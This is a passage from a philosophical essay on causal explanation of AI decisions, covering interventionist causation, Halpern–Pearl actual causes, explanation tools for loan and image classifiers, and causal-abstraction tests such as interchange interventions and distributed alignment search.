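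The solution depends on actions rarely sharing a cause with their apparent results. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives reason to doubt that this is generally so. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and their children would do better in examinations anyway, so the correlation between school and results exaggerates the school's effect. Gijsbers and de Bruin can answer that they rely on actions that break a habit, often on a whim, and that choosing a school is rarely like that. Their account is plausible for apple trees. It explains how people form causal beliefs that are mostly right, but anyone who wants to rely on a particular belief still has to ask whether the action behind it was random enough.

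### Attempts to restore the reduction

Some philosophers want to keep structural equations but remove the circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, which Woodward wrote, describes two such proposals. Reutlinger, who had defended nonreductive analysis in 2011, argued in 2012 that Woodward's interventions are unnecessary because one can instead imagine a Lewis-style miracle that sets X to a new value and work out whether Y would change. Luke Glynn made a similar proposal in 2013. Woodward replies that without causal information, it is unclear where in the model to insert the miracle. Woodward is a party to this dispute, but his reply has some force. In the example with X, Y and Z, a miracle that changes X alone leaves Y unchanged, and one has to know that Z lies on a separate route to think of holding it fixed.

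Papineau's proposal is more ambitious. He complains that philosophers who use causal models help themselves to equations with a direction and rarely explain where the direction comes from. His answer is that it comes from probabilities. Suppose that weight W and anxiety A are uncorrelated and both affect blood pressure H, so that

H = aW + bA + e

where e is a noise term standing for everything else that affects H. W and A have their own noise terms, and all three terms are independent. One can rearrange the equations so that H comes first and W and A depend on it. But the noise terms are then no longer independent, because among people with the same blood pressure the heavier ones tend to be less anxious. Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent.

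This definition contains no causal term. Papineau acknowledges that it has counterexamples, since one can contrive systems of equations that meet the condition but get the causes wrong. He hopes to exclude them by requiring that the equations be genuine laws and by distinguishing macroscopic from microscopic quantities. It is too early to say whether this will succeed, and earlier attempts have a poor record. Kistler surveys approaches based on laws, probabilities, powers, counterfactuals, interventions and processes, and concludes that none provides a complete reductive analysis.

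### Whether the AI problem is a case of the general complaint

The general complaint is about what "cause" means, whereas Chang's problem is about what someone investigating an AI system knows. Either problem can arise without the other.

An auditor wants to know whether the bank's network refused a loan because it classed the applicant as unlikely to repay. If Lewis was right that causation reduces to similarity between worlds, the auditor should consider the closest world in which the network classed the applicant differently. But the auditor doesn't know which internal state would have to be different in that world, or whether the network classes applicants in this way at all. Papineau's account would not help either, because its laws relate quantities that someone has already picked out. It also needs each quantity to vary partly independently of the others, and there is little such independence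 inside a typical network, because the input and the weights fully determine the value of each internal unit.

Even if causation is primitive and nobody ever defines it, the programmer who wrote the loan model's equations into the bank's system can still use them to explain every refusal.

So Chang is wrong to treat the AI problem as an instance of the complaint about nonreductive accounts. It has more in common with the problem of genesis, which also concerns knowledge. *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015) brings the two debates closer together, because it defends the interventionist account as a contribution to method rather than a theory of what causation is. But the problem of genesis is about how anyone could acquire causal knowledge from nothing, whereas the auditor already knows a great deal about causes, including how computers work, and lacks knowledge of one network.

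Woodward's reply does apply to part of Chang's argument, because nobody has to know in advance how the variables are related. An auditor who can set P (likely to repay) from outside can find out whether it affects A (approval), just as researchers can test a drug without knowing whether it works. Calculating what would happen if P were 1, as Pearl does, requires the equation for A, but Woodward's approach only requires the auditor to set P to 1 in the running system and look at the output.

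The reply was not meant to show where the variables come from. In a passage that Baumgartner quotes, Woodward compares theories of causation "once we fix our representational repertory", meaning once we have chosen a set of variables.

Michael Strevens argues that a badly chosen set of variables can even make something look like an intervention when it is not. In his example, which Strandin recounts, salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine. It also hardens their arteries, which raises their risk of heart disease, while the wine lowers the risk by just enough to cancel this out on average. In a model with only salt, water and heart disease, salt seems to have no effect on the disease except through water drinking, so it passes as an intervention on water drinking. But the people whom salt leads to drink water get more heart disease, because they have the hardened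 arteries without the wine, and the model would wrongly count water as a cause. Woodward holds that adding variables never removes a contributing cause (one that may act through intermediate steps), and Strevens offers the case as a counterexample. If Strevens is right, an experimenter can follow Woodward's conditions within the chosen variable set and still get the wrong answer.

### Interventions inside a network

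The regress about interventions, at least, is much milder in a network than in medicine. An experimenter can run the network on an application, run it again on the same application with one unit's value overwritten, and compare the outputs. Here is what each of Woodward's conditions requires in the two settings:

| Condition | In a drug trial | For a single unit in a network |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The coin toss alone must determine who takes the drug, so patients have to follow their assignment | The program overwrites the unit's value, so the units that feed into it no longer affect it |
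| M2 | The assignment must not help patients by raising their hopes | The change can reach the output only along connections that leave the unit, and the experimenter can list them all |
| M3 | Nothing that affects recovery may influence the assignment | The experimenter picks the value, at random if necessary, and the application is the same in both runs |
| M4 | Patients on the drug must not also get a better ward | The input and all units that do not depend on the overwritten one keep their values |

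A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, and must therefore rely on averages over groups and on assumptions about what else differs between them. In the network, the experimenter can check each condition by reading the program. Following Baumgartner, one could still ask how the experimenter knows that the computer overwrites the value as instructed. This is ordinary knowledge about computers, which people can test in other ways and which doesn't depend on what this network has learned. An auditor who isn't trying to define causation can also take the notion as primitive, which by Baumgartner's account ends the regress.

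But all of this concerns single units, and the auditor asked about P. According to Strandin, Woodward requires only a coherent idea of what it would be to change the variable and some basis for saying what would follow, even if the intervention is physically impossible. A unit meets both requirements, because its value is a number and the rest of the program determines what happens when that number changes. P meets neither until someone has specified which states of the network count as P = 1.

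Adding P to a variable set that already contains all the units does not solve this. Baumgartner considers a similar case, in which nobody can change a mental state without changing the brain state it depends on. If the brain state affects behaviour by a route that does not include the mental state, nothing satisfies the conditions for an intervention on the mental state, so by Woodward's 2003 definitions the mental state causes no behaviour. The same reasoning applies to P and the units that carry it. An experimenter cannot change P while holding those units fixed, so P would not count as a cause of approval in a set that contains them, though it could in a set with only income, credit score, P and approval.

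## The view that the system already supplies the variables

One reply to the circularity problem is that an auditor does not need P, the network's supposed classification of an applicant as likely to repay, because an AI system already comes with known variables. The program lists every neuron (a unit of the network) and the equations that connect them. The developers also chose the input features, so anyone can build a causal model from just those features and the output.

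### Neurons as variables

A neural network is already a directed graph of equations, so Chang suggests converting it into a structural equation model, with the neurons as variables and their weighted sums as equations. Chang describes neurons that are either on or off, but the conversion also works for neurons with other numerical values, since a structural equation can return any number.

Consider a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) and one output. The inputs are I (income over $45,000), C (credit score over 650) and H (the applicant owns a home), each 1 or 0. The network computes

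n₁ = step(I + C + H − 2.5)

n₂ = step(I + C − H − 1.5)

s = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂

where step(z) is 1 if z is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. The bank approves the loan if the score s is over 0.5.

For an applicant with a low income, a good credit score and a rented home, I = 0, C = 1 and H = 0. Then n₁ = step(−1.5) = 0 and n₂ = step(−0.5) = 0, so s = 0 and the bank refuses the loan. To find what would have happened if n₂ had been on, we replace its equation with n₂ = 1 and solve again. The inputs and n₁ keep their values, and s = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the bank would have approved the loan. This answer is exact, and anyone with access to the program can check it by overwriting the neuron's value and running the rest of the program.

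Chang replies that we know the equations but not what the neurons stand for. Suppose someone is testing a face-recognition system for gender bias. No pixel records a person's gender, so a system that uses gender has to encode it in some combination of intermediate neurons, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts.

Trying all eight possible inputs to the small network shows what its neurons respond to. n₁ is on only for homeowners with a high income and a good credit score, and n₂ only for non-owners with both. The bank therefore approves exactly the applicants whom the original loan model approves, yet neither neuron is P. If we define P as 1 whenever at least one of them is on, there are three ways to set P to 1, and they give different scores. The score is 0.8 with n₁ alone, 0.6 with n₂ alone, and 1.4 with both, a state that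 no application produces. Chang notes this difficulty too, citing the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who showed that a counterfactual about several variables at once can correspond to several interventions with different results. Someone could add a rule that turns on n₁ for homeowners and n₂ for everyone else, but the network's equations do not contain that rule.

Chang overstates the problem in concluding that the conversion leads straight back to circularity. The original complaint was that nobody knows the variables or how they are related, but the auditor now has a complete set of variables and every relation between them. The auditor still lacks an interpretation in McDonald's sense, which assigns real properties to the variables' values. This gap is serious for a large network. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ possible images of only 1,000 black or white pixels, so nobody can list the inputs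 that turn each neuron on.

### Causation and mathematical functions

Some would object that these equations aren't causal. A network is a mathematical function, and the number 3 does not cause its square to be 9. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives the example that if 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than 1 and itself. This seems true, but it is not a causal claim, because mathematical objects cannot be causally related. Baron uses the example only to show that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation, and goes on to look for the causes of networks' outputs.

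The objection is right about the function but doesn't apply to a computer that runs it. The computer stores a value for n₂ in memory, then uses it to calculate s. Overwriting the stored value changes s but not the inputs. Saying that n₂ causes s is shorthand for this physical process.

If a network performs two rounds of multiplication and addition with no step function between them, a programmer can merge the rounds into one. The new program gives the same output for every input but no longer computes the intermediate values. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore supply different hidden variables.

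### Input features as variables

Many tools for explaining single outputs ignore the neurons and use only the input features. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes the causal model behind such tools. It has two layers, with the features in the first and the output in the second. The network itself serves as the equation for the output, so the tool can run it and nobody has to write the equation. The model assumes that no feature affects any other and that every combination of feature values is possible.

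For a loan application, the model would contain income, credit score and approval but not P, so it can't show how the system gets from income to refusal. It can show which features caused the refusal, given a definition of actual cause.

Many recent tools use the definition of actual cause that Halpern published in 2015, which modifies earlier ones by Halpern and Pearl. X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given model and context if three conditions hold.

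- **AC1:** X = x and φ are both true.
- **AC2:** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that φ would be false if X were x′ and the variables in W kept their actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have been different without the cause. In a two-layer model, W makes no difference because the other features would keep their values anyway, so AC2 tests only whether changing the features in X changes the output.

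Under the earlier definition, an investigator could also set other variables to values they did not actually have, within limits. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier takes four features, each 1 or 0, and returns 0 for the input ⟨1, 0, 0, 1⟩. Changing the first feature alone changes the output to 1, so that feature is a cause on its own. Changing the second alone has no effect, and neither does changing the third and fourth together, but changing the second, third and fourth together changes the output. The second feature is therefore also a cause, though a weaker one.

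The degree of responsibility measures this difference in strength. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that have to change before changing the feature in question makes a difference. The first feature has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. If at least two other features have to change first for the second feature, it has k = 2 and a responsibility of 1/3. A feature that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

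The developers supply the features, but the investigator still decides which may vary. Bertossi points out that someone might exclude the third feature from intervention because its value must always be 0. The third feature could then no longer help make the second feature a cause, and the second feature's responsibility might fall.

### Robert's refusal

The biased system refuses Robert, whose low income and old age are each enough for refusal. Its two-layer model is the equation R = max(L, O) given earlier. Changing either feature alone leaves R at 1, so by the simple counterfactual test neither fact caused the refusal, although together they explain it completely.

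As Chang describes it, Robert's case is one of overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes both operate. It has the same structure as Chockler and Halpern's example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match would have been enough. Chang calls it preemption, like Suzy shattering a bottle with a rock just before Billy's rock arrives. But preemption requires one potential cause to stop the other from having its effect, and nothing in Chang's description stops Robert's age from having its effect. Robert's case would be preemption only in the second model worked out earlier, where the system checks income first.

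The three tests give these verdicts:

| Test | Overdetermination: both reasons operate | Preemption: the income check comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual test | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Earlier Halpern–Pearl definition | Each is a cause on its own | Only low income is a cause |
| Modified definition | Only the two together are a cause | Only low income is a cause |

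The earlier definition counts age as a cause because the refusal depends on it once income is set high. The modified definition doesn't allow income to be set high, because Robert's income was in fact low, so the only way to change the outcome is to change both age and income. But in the preemption case, it lets us hold fixed the fact that the age check did not trigger the refusal. If his income had been high and that fact had stayed the same, the system would have approved the loan. Chang describes handling the bottle case this way, by holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit it. This method doesn't help with overdetermination, where there is no such intermediate fact to hold fixed.

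The two Halpern–Pearl definitions disagree partly because they use the word "cause" differently. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) follows Halpern's convention that a part of a cause is itself a cause. Under that convention, both definitions count Robert's age as a cause, and its responsibility is 1/2.

Chang infers from the case that Wachter and colleagues' search would fail to reveal the age bias. Changing one feature at a time would miss the bias, but their search can change several at once. Here it would have to return a younger Robert with a higher income, so the explanation would mention age. An auditor who then confirms that a higher income alone would not have secured the loan can conclude that Robert's age is enough for a refusal.

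Degrees of responsibility can also obscure a feature's influence. Suppose a system refuses applicants on any of eleven grounds, including age, and an applicant meets all eleven. The refusal stands unless all eleven change, so age has a responsibility of only 1/11. An auditor who looks only for features with high responsibility might overlook age, even though the system would refuse this applicant for age alone.

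### Tests on formulas and images

Researchers can check a tool's answers directly when they know the rule a network has learned. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random logical formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained a network on each until it made no mistakes. They calculated each variable's exact responsibility from the formula and compared it with the importance that several tools assigned to it. An earlier benchmark had counted a variable as relevant only if changing it alone would change the result. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object that both values matter in "true or true", which has the same structure as Robert's case.

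They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. For formulas with 10 variables that could include "not" and "exclusive or", their own tool, B-ReX, scored 0.072. Integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, scored 0.105. Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average contribution as features are added in different orders, scored 0.269. For formulas with only "and" and "or", B-ReX scored 0.046 and Shapley values 0.175.

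These results show that B-ReX approximates responsibility well, but not that it explains decisions better, because the comparison treats responsibility as the correct measure of importance and B-ReX is designed to estimate responsibility. Someone who thinks importance should reflect a feature's average contribution would not accept that standard.

With images, the features are pixels. Kelly and Chockler give each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if their tool, ReX, has masked it, here by blacking it out. The output variable is 1 if the network still gives its original answer. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network gives that answer when only those pixels are visible, and necessary if masking them changes the answer. Finding minimal sets exactly is intractable, so ReX estimates each pixel's responsibility and adds pixels in order of responsibility until the set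 is both sufficient and necessary.

The tests covered three networks and three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 images from ImageNet. On average, ReX found a sufficient set of 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. LIME, a widely used tool that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, needed about 14%. But a small sufficient set can misrepresent how the network treats the whole photograph. In one case a few pixels were enough for the answer "washbasin", but the network's confidence was 0.04, against 0.6 for the full image. To match the original confidence as well, ReX needed about 53% of the image on average and LIME about 54%.

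Sufficiency also depends on the background. For a photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels on a black background was enough for the network to give the right answer. When Kelly and Chockler uncovered a few more pixels of the photograph, the network's answer changed to a young newt. The small set is therefore sufficient only if everything else is black, and the researchers chose black. They allow other backgrounds, such as part of another image.

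A pixel explanation also doesn't show what the network detects in the pixels. If the pixels cover a ladybird's back, the network may be responding to the spots, the colour or the outline. Kelly and Chockler say they don't claim that causal explanations are easier to interpret than others. The system supplies the pixels as variables, so nobody has to guess them, but people's questions about an image are rarely about its pixels.

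### Features that depend on one another

Two-layer models assume that no feature affects another. This is often false, and Chockler and Halpern name causal connections between pixels as a subject for future research. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) drop the assumption for binary features. They put a structural equation model of the features in front of the network, so that changing one feature can alter others before the network computes its output.

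In their example, a bank's network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank classes 0.5 or above as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow and no guarantor. Negative cashflow without a guarantor normally leads to unsecured exposure, but it doesn't for this applicant. Strobel and colleagues find two minimal causes of the high-risk classification. One is high expenses, since without them the risk would be 0.41. The other is negative cashflow, but only if unsecured exposure is held at its actual value. The set W in AC2 therefore affects the result, which it cannot do in a two-layer model.

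The result depends on how the exception is written. Here, an exogenous variable reverses the rule for unsecured exposure, so if this applicant's cashflow were not negative, the model would give the applicant unsecured exposure and the risk would stay high, which is a strange thing to believe about a borrower. If the exception had switched the rule off instead, removing the negative cashflow would have been enough to change the classification, even though the network and the applicant's actual features are the same in both versions.

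Listing every minimal cause takes a great deal of computation. Strobel and colleagues reduce this work with an algorithm that tests candidates in groups. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output for each group, discards the group if the output cannot cross the threshold, and otherwise splits it and tries again. With a limit of 180 seconds, the algorithm completed every run on models of up to 28 variables, whereas exhaustive search did so only up to 20. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a tool that reports a single cause will often leave others out.

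They also studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network to predict which households' benefit decisions contained errors, so that officials could choose cases to review. It was right 62.8% of the time, slightly better than the 60.3% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. The network received 20 yes-or-no features. Ten came from the records, and the other ten followed from those ten by rules in federal regulations. For example, a household "has an elderly or disabled member" if it has an elderly member or a disabled one.

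The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct combinations of features. With the rules in the model, the median number of causes per combination was 23. When Strobel and colleagues treated all 20 features as independent, the median rose to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, because the network's output no longer changed once the rules had updated the other features.

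These 167 are still correct about the network, since changing only those entries does change its output. But they are wrong about households, because no household can have an elderly member without having an elderly or disabled one. An intervention that sets the entries this way describes something impossible. McDonald's requirement that different variables stand for distinct things excludes such pairs. Strobel and colleagues' method does not fully avoid the problem either. They acknowledge that a cause it returns may be one of the ten derived features, which people can change only by changing the facts behind them.

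The regulations supplied the rules in this case, although the researchers left out deductions, state waivers and special households. Most decisions have no such document. Strobel and colleagues assume that someone provides the causal model of the features, from expert knowledge or by learning it from data. Without the independence assumption, someone must therefore know how the variables are related, a requirement the two-layer model had avoided. The two-layer model is enough if the question is only what the network does with its input.

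### Complete lists of causes

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether the explanation has left anything out. Baron distinguishes *basic causal certification*, which guarantees that whatever a method reports is a genuine cause, from *complete causal certification*, which guarantees that the method reports every cause.

Baron separates two kinds of variable to see which guarantee Wachter and colleagues' method can offer. ML-variables are the input features of the machine-learning system. PW-variables, named after Pearl and Woodward, are the variables of the causal model. A PW-variable may include several features, but each feature belongs to exactly one PW-variable, because otherwise nobody could change one PW-variable while holding the others fixed. A PW-variable is a cause if changing it, with the others fixed, changes the output.

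The method passes this test for basic certification. Suppose the nearest successful application differs from the actual one in income and marital status. These two features can be combined into one PW-variable. Changing that variable changes the output, so income and marital status are jointly a cause, and each is what Baron calls part of a cause. The same reasoning applies to any set of features that the search changes.

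The method cannot offer complete certification because it searches only for the nearest changes. Baron imagines an applicant who suspects that a bank's system refused him because of his race. The bank has designed its distance measure so that a change of race always counts as further than any other change. Race may well be a cause of the refusal, but it would never appear in the explanation.

Baron therefore proposes a mixed strategy. The first stage tests every feature and every group of features at all possible values, and records which changes alter the output. The second stage runs the usual search for changes that a person could realistically make. Applicants receive both results, with the list of causes in a searchable database. The causes would help Alex challenge the decision, while the realistic changes would be more useful to someone who wants to apply again. Baron leaves open whether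 the first stage is computationally feasible. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and each group needs tests at many combinations of values.

Baron's definition is also too broad. It counts a feature as part of a cause if the feature isn't a cause on its own but is one in combination with others. Suppose the network ignores the applicant's shoe size. Raising the applicant's income and changing their shoe size together still alters the output, so shoe size is part of a cause. The complete list would then include every irrelevant feature. AC3 in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition excludes shoe size because income alone is enough, and Baron's account needs a similar condition.

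Baron's verdict on Robert depends on the values at which the other variables are held fixed. The definition's wording is "at some value", which would make Robert's age a cause on its own, because age matters when income is high. But Baron then explains that holding variables fixed means keeping them at their actual values. Then only age and income together are a cause, as in the modified definition, and a complete list would still mention Robert's age.

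The mixed strategy requires a list of the input features, the values each can take, and the alternative output the applicant has in mind. A bank's developers can provide all of these. However, the list covers only what the application form records, and if the input were a photograph, it would be a list of pixels.

### Features that people can recognise

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) was an early attempt to explain image classifiers using features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing, rather than pixels. The method is meant for outside auditors who can see a system's outputs but not its internals. It starts with images that people have labelled with these features, adds the classifier's output for each image, and uses statistical patterns to infer which features cause the output.

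The list of features may be incomplete. If the lighting in a photograph affects the output and nobody recorded it, a feature that tends to occur with the lighting can look like a cause. Sani and colleagues therefore chose FCI, an algorithm that allows for unrecorded common causes. It begins with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection when the two are statistically independent, given some of the other variables. The remaining patterns sometimes reveal the direction of influence. An arrow from a feature to the output means that the feature is a cause, and a two-headed arrow means that something unrecorded affects both. Some connections stay ambiguous. The algorithm assumes that independence in the data reflects the absence of a causal connection rather than two influences that happen to cancel out.

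Sani and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They generated images of bars, circles and triangles and built a classifier whose output depended only on whether an image contained a vertical or a horizontal bar. Triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars, so they also correlated with the output. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the list of features. The algorithm correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and connected triangles to the output with a two-headed arrow. A method based only on correlations would have counted triangles as important.

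They then used two real collections, the first of which had 3,538 photographs of birds in nine groups, with 312 recorded attributes that they combined into 26. Their classifier classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. Over 50 resamplings of the data, the algorithm most often selected wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes of the classifier's answer. LIME, applied to the same classifier, highlighted regions of the bird's body, so it couldn't separate wing shape from wing pattern.

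The second collection had 240 chest X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients, with seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. The classifier was 74.55% accurate on 55 test images. Across 100 resamplings, the findings most consistently identified as possible causes were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because doctors associate these findings with pneumonia. But that is weak evidence that the classifier uses them, since a network can reach the right answer from something no doctor would consider. The experiment with shapes is stronger evidence for the method because the researchers knew which features that classifier used.

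The method does not need a causal model of the features, which Strobel and colleagues have to assume, and it uses concepts that people understand. But someone has to choose the features and label every image. If a hospital's X-rays carried a printed tag that affected the classifier and nobody had recorded it, the algorithm could at best indicate with a two-headed arrow that something was missing. An investigator would then have to think of the tag, label the images for it and run the analysis again.

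## The view that variables can be proposed first and tested afterwards

Another reply to Chang is that people can start by guessing a model's variables. An auditor who suspects that a bank's network classifies applicants by likelihood of repayment (P) can write down the loan model, work out what it predicts under various interventions, and check whether the network behaves that way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the investigator first proposes what the network computes and then searches for where it does so.

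On this view, the auditor only has to guess the variables in advance, and a wrong guess does little harm if an experiment can reject it. This also addresses Meno's question about how to recognise the right answer, since the right variables are those whose predictions hold. But the strategy needs a test that works for a variable like P, which may not be carried by any single neuron, and a source of good guesses.

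### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction defines what it is for a proposed model to be true of a network. It compares two structural equation models of the same system. The low-level model L is the network itself, with neurons as variables. The high-level model H is the hypothesis and usually has only a few variables. An alignment map, τ, says which states of the neurons count as which values of each high-level variable, and a second map, ω, pairs interventions on the neurons with interventions on the high-level variables. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input and every intervention i that ω covers,

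τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Intervening on the neurons, running the network, and translating the outcome into high-level terms (the left side) must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model (the right side).

The small bank network described earlier passes this test. Its neuron n₁ is on for homeowners with a high income and a good credit score, n₂ is on for non-owners with both, and the bank approves if 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ is over 0.5. Let the alignment map set P = 0 when both neurons are off and P = 1 otherwise. Suppose we set n₁ to 0 and n₂ to 1 for an applicant with a low income. The score is 0.6, so the bank approves. The matching intervention in the loan model sets P to 1, and the equation A = P also gives approval. The other two combinations with P = 1 lead to approval too, and turning both neurons off leads to refusal. The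 loan model is therefore a causal abstraction of this network, even though neither neuron is P and the model has no variable for home ownership.

### When a high-level variable is sound

The three ways of setting P to 1 give three different scores, and Chang treats this kind of ambiguity as a difficulty. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) shows when it is one, using the example of total cholesterol. Researchers used to test its effect on heart disease by assigning patients to diets that changed it, and got contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk is LDL minus HDL, and that a patient has 3 units of LDL and 1 of HDL, giving a total of 4 and a risk of 2. A diet that adds a unit of LDL raises the total to 5 and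 the risk to 3, while a diet that adds a unit of HDL also raises the total to 5 but lowers the risk to 1. So setting total cholesterol to 5 has no single effect on heart disease.

A high-level variable is sound only if every way of realising a given value has the same effect on the other variables in the model. For example, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a linear model, one can replace a group of causes and a group of effects with their averages if each cause has the same total influence on the effects. They also require ω to match every high-level intervention with at least one low-level intervention that carries it out. If one low-level intervention includes another, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts.

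Whether a variable is sound depends on what else is in the model. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a plain-language essay on the paper, points out that total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total. Similarly, P is sound in a model that ends with approval, but if the bank also used the score to set the interest rate, P would be unsound in a model that included the rate.

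Soundness also depends on which interventions are allowed. If someone set n₁ to 0 and n₂ to 0.5, a value n₂ never takes in normal use, the score would be 0.3 and the bank would refuse. But the alignment map assigns P = 1 to this state, so the match with the loan model would fail.

The essay's method of judging high-level variables by a lower-level model could lead to a regress, because the lower-level model's own variables may also need justifying. For a neural network, the regress ends with the neurons, which the program already lists.

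### Interchange interventions

To test a hypothesis about a variable P, an investigator has to set P in the network, apparently without knowing which internal state counts as P = 1. An interchange intervention avoids this difficulty by copying in the network's state on another input. If the hypothesis is right, the copied state carries the value P had for that input.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location and then adds z. The test goes as follows:

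1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the state at the location supposed to carry S. If the hypothesis is right, this state stands for 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the state at that location with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs can't distinguish it from some of its rivals. If the location carried y + z, the copied state would stand for 11, and adding the base input's x would also give 12. A different source input separates them:

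| What the location carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Investigators therefore use many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. Here there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source. An accuracy of 100% on all of them, along with a similar result for z, would establish that the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network. A location that carried x alone would score 10%, because the output would match the prediction only when the two inputs had the same y. Even a location with no influence on the output would score 6.7%, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

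An interchange intervention is a stricter test than probing, an older method in which researchers train a small separate model to read a variable from the network's internal state. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, while an interchange intervention succeeds only if changing the state changes the output in the predicted way.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to carry other variables. Copying whole neurons then fails even if the hypothesis is correct. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1:

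h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 (true if positive)

The hypothesis is that the network carries x₁ and x₂ separately and then combines them. Take the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should make the output true. If we copy h₁, which is 0.60 for the source, and leave h₂ at 0.94, the output is −0.26, which is false. The test fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. But the combination y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals x₂. Copying y₁ from the source, leaving y₂ at its base value, and converting back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which is true, as predicted.

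The axes y₁ and y₂ are the old axes turned by 20 degrees. Distributed alignment search, introduced in the 2023 paper, finds such a rotation automatically. It applies a trial rotation to the internal states for the base and the source, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error over many pairs. Only the alignment map changes, not the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the coordinates not assigned to any variable hold activity that should make no difference to the behaviour being studied. The investigator still has to provide the high-level model and choose where in the network to look.

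The 2023 paper tried the method on a network that classifies whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search found an alignment with 100% accuracy, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60%.

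Another experiment shows how a successful test can mislead. A language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The variable "the first word entails the second" passed the test with 100% accuracy. But a further search split the part of the network that carried this variable into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. That part of the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

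A flexible search may also find structure that isn't there. When the researchers applied the method to untrained networks with random weights, accuracy stayed at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Later studies therefore check an alignment on inputs not used in the search.

### Tests on language models

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, were the first to apply the approach to a large language model, Alpaca, which has 7 billion weights. They gave it a price range and an amount, and asked it to answer yes only if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time. They proposed four high-level models, all of which would solve the task perfectly, so the correct answers alone could not favour one over another. Interchange interventions could:

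| Proposed intermediate variable | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Two variables, one for each limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

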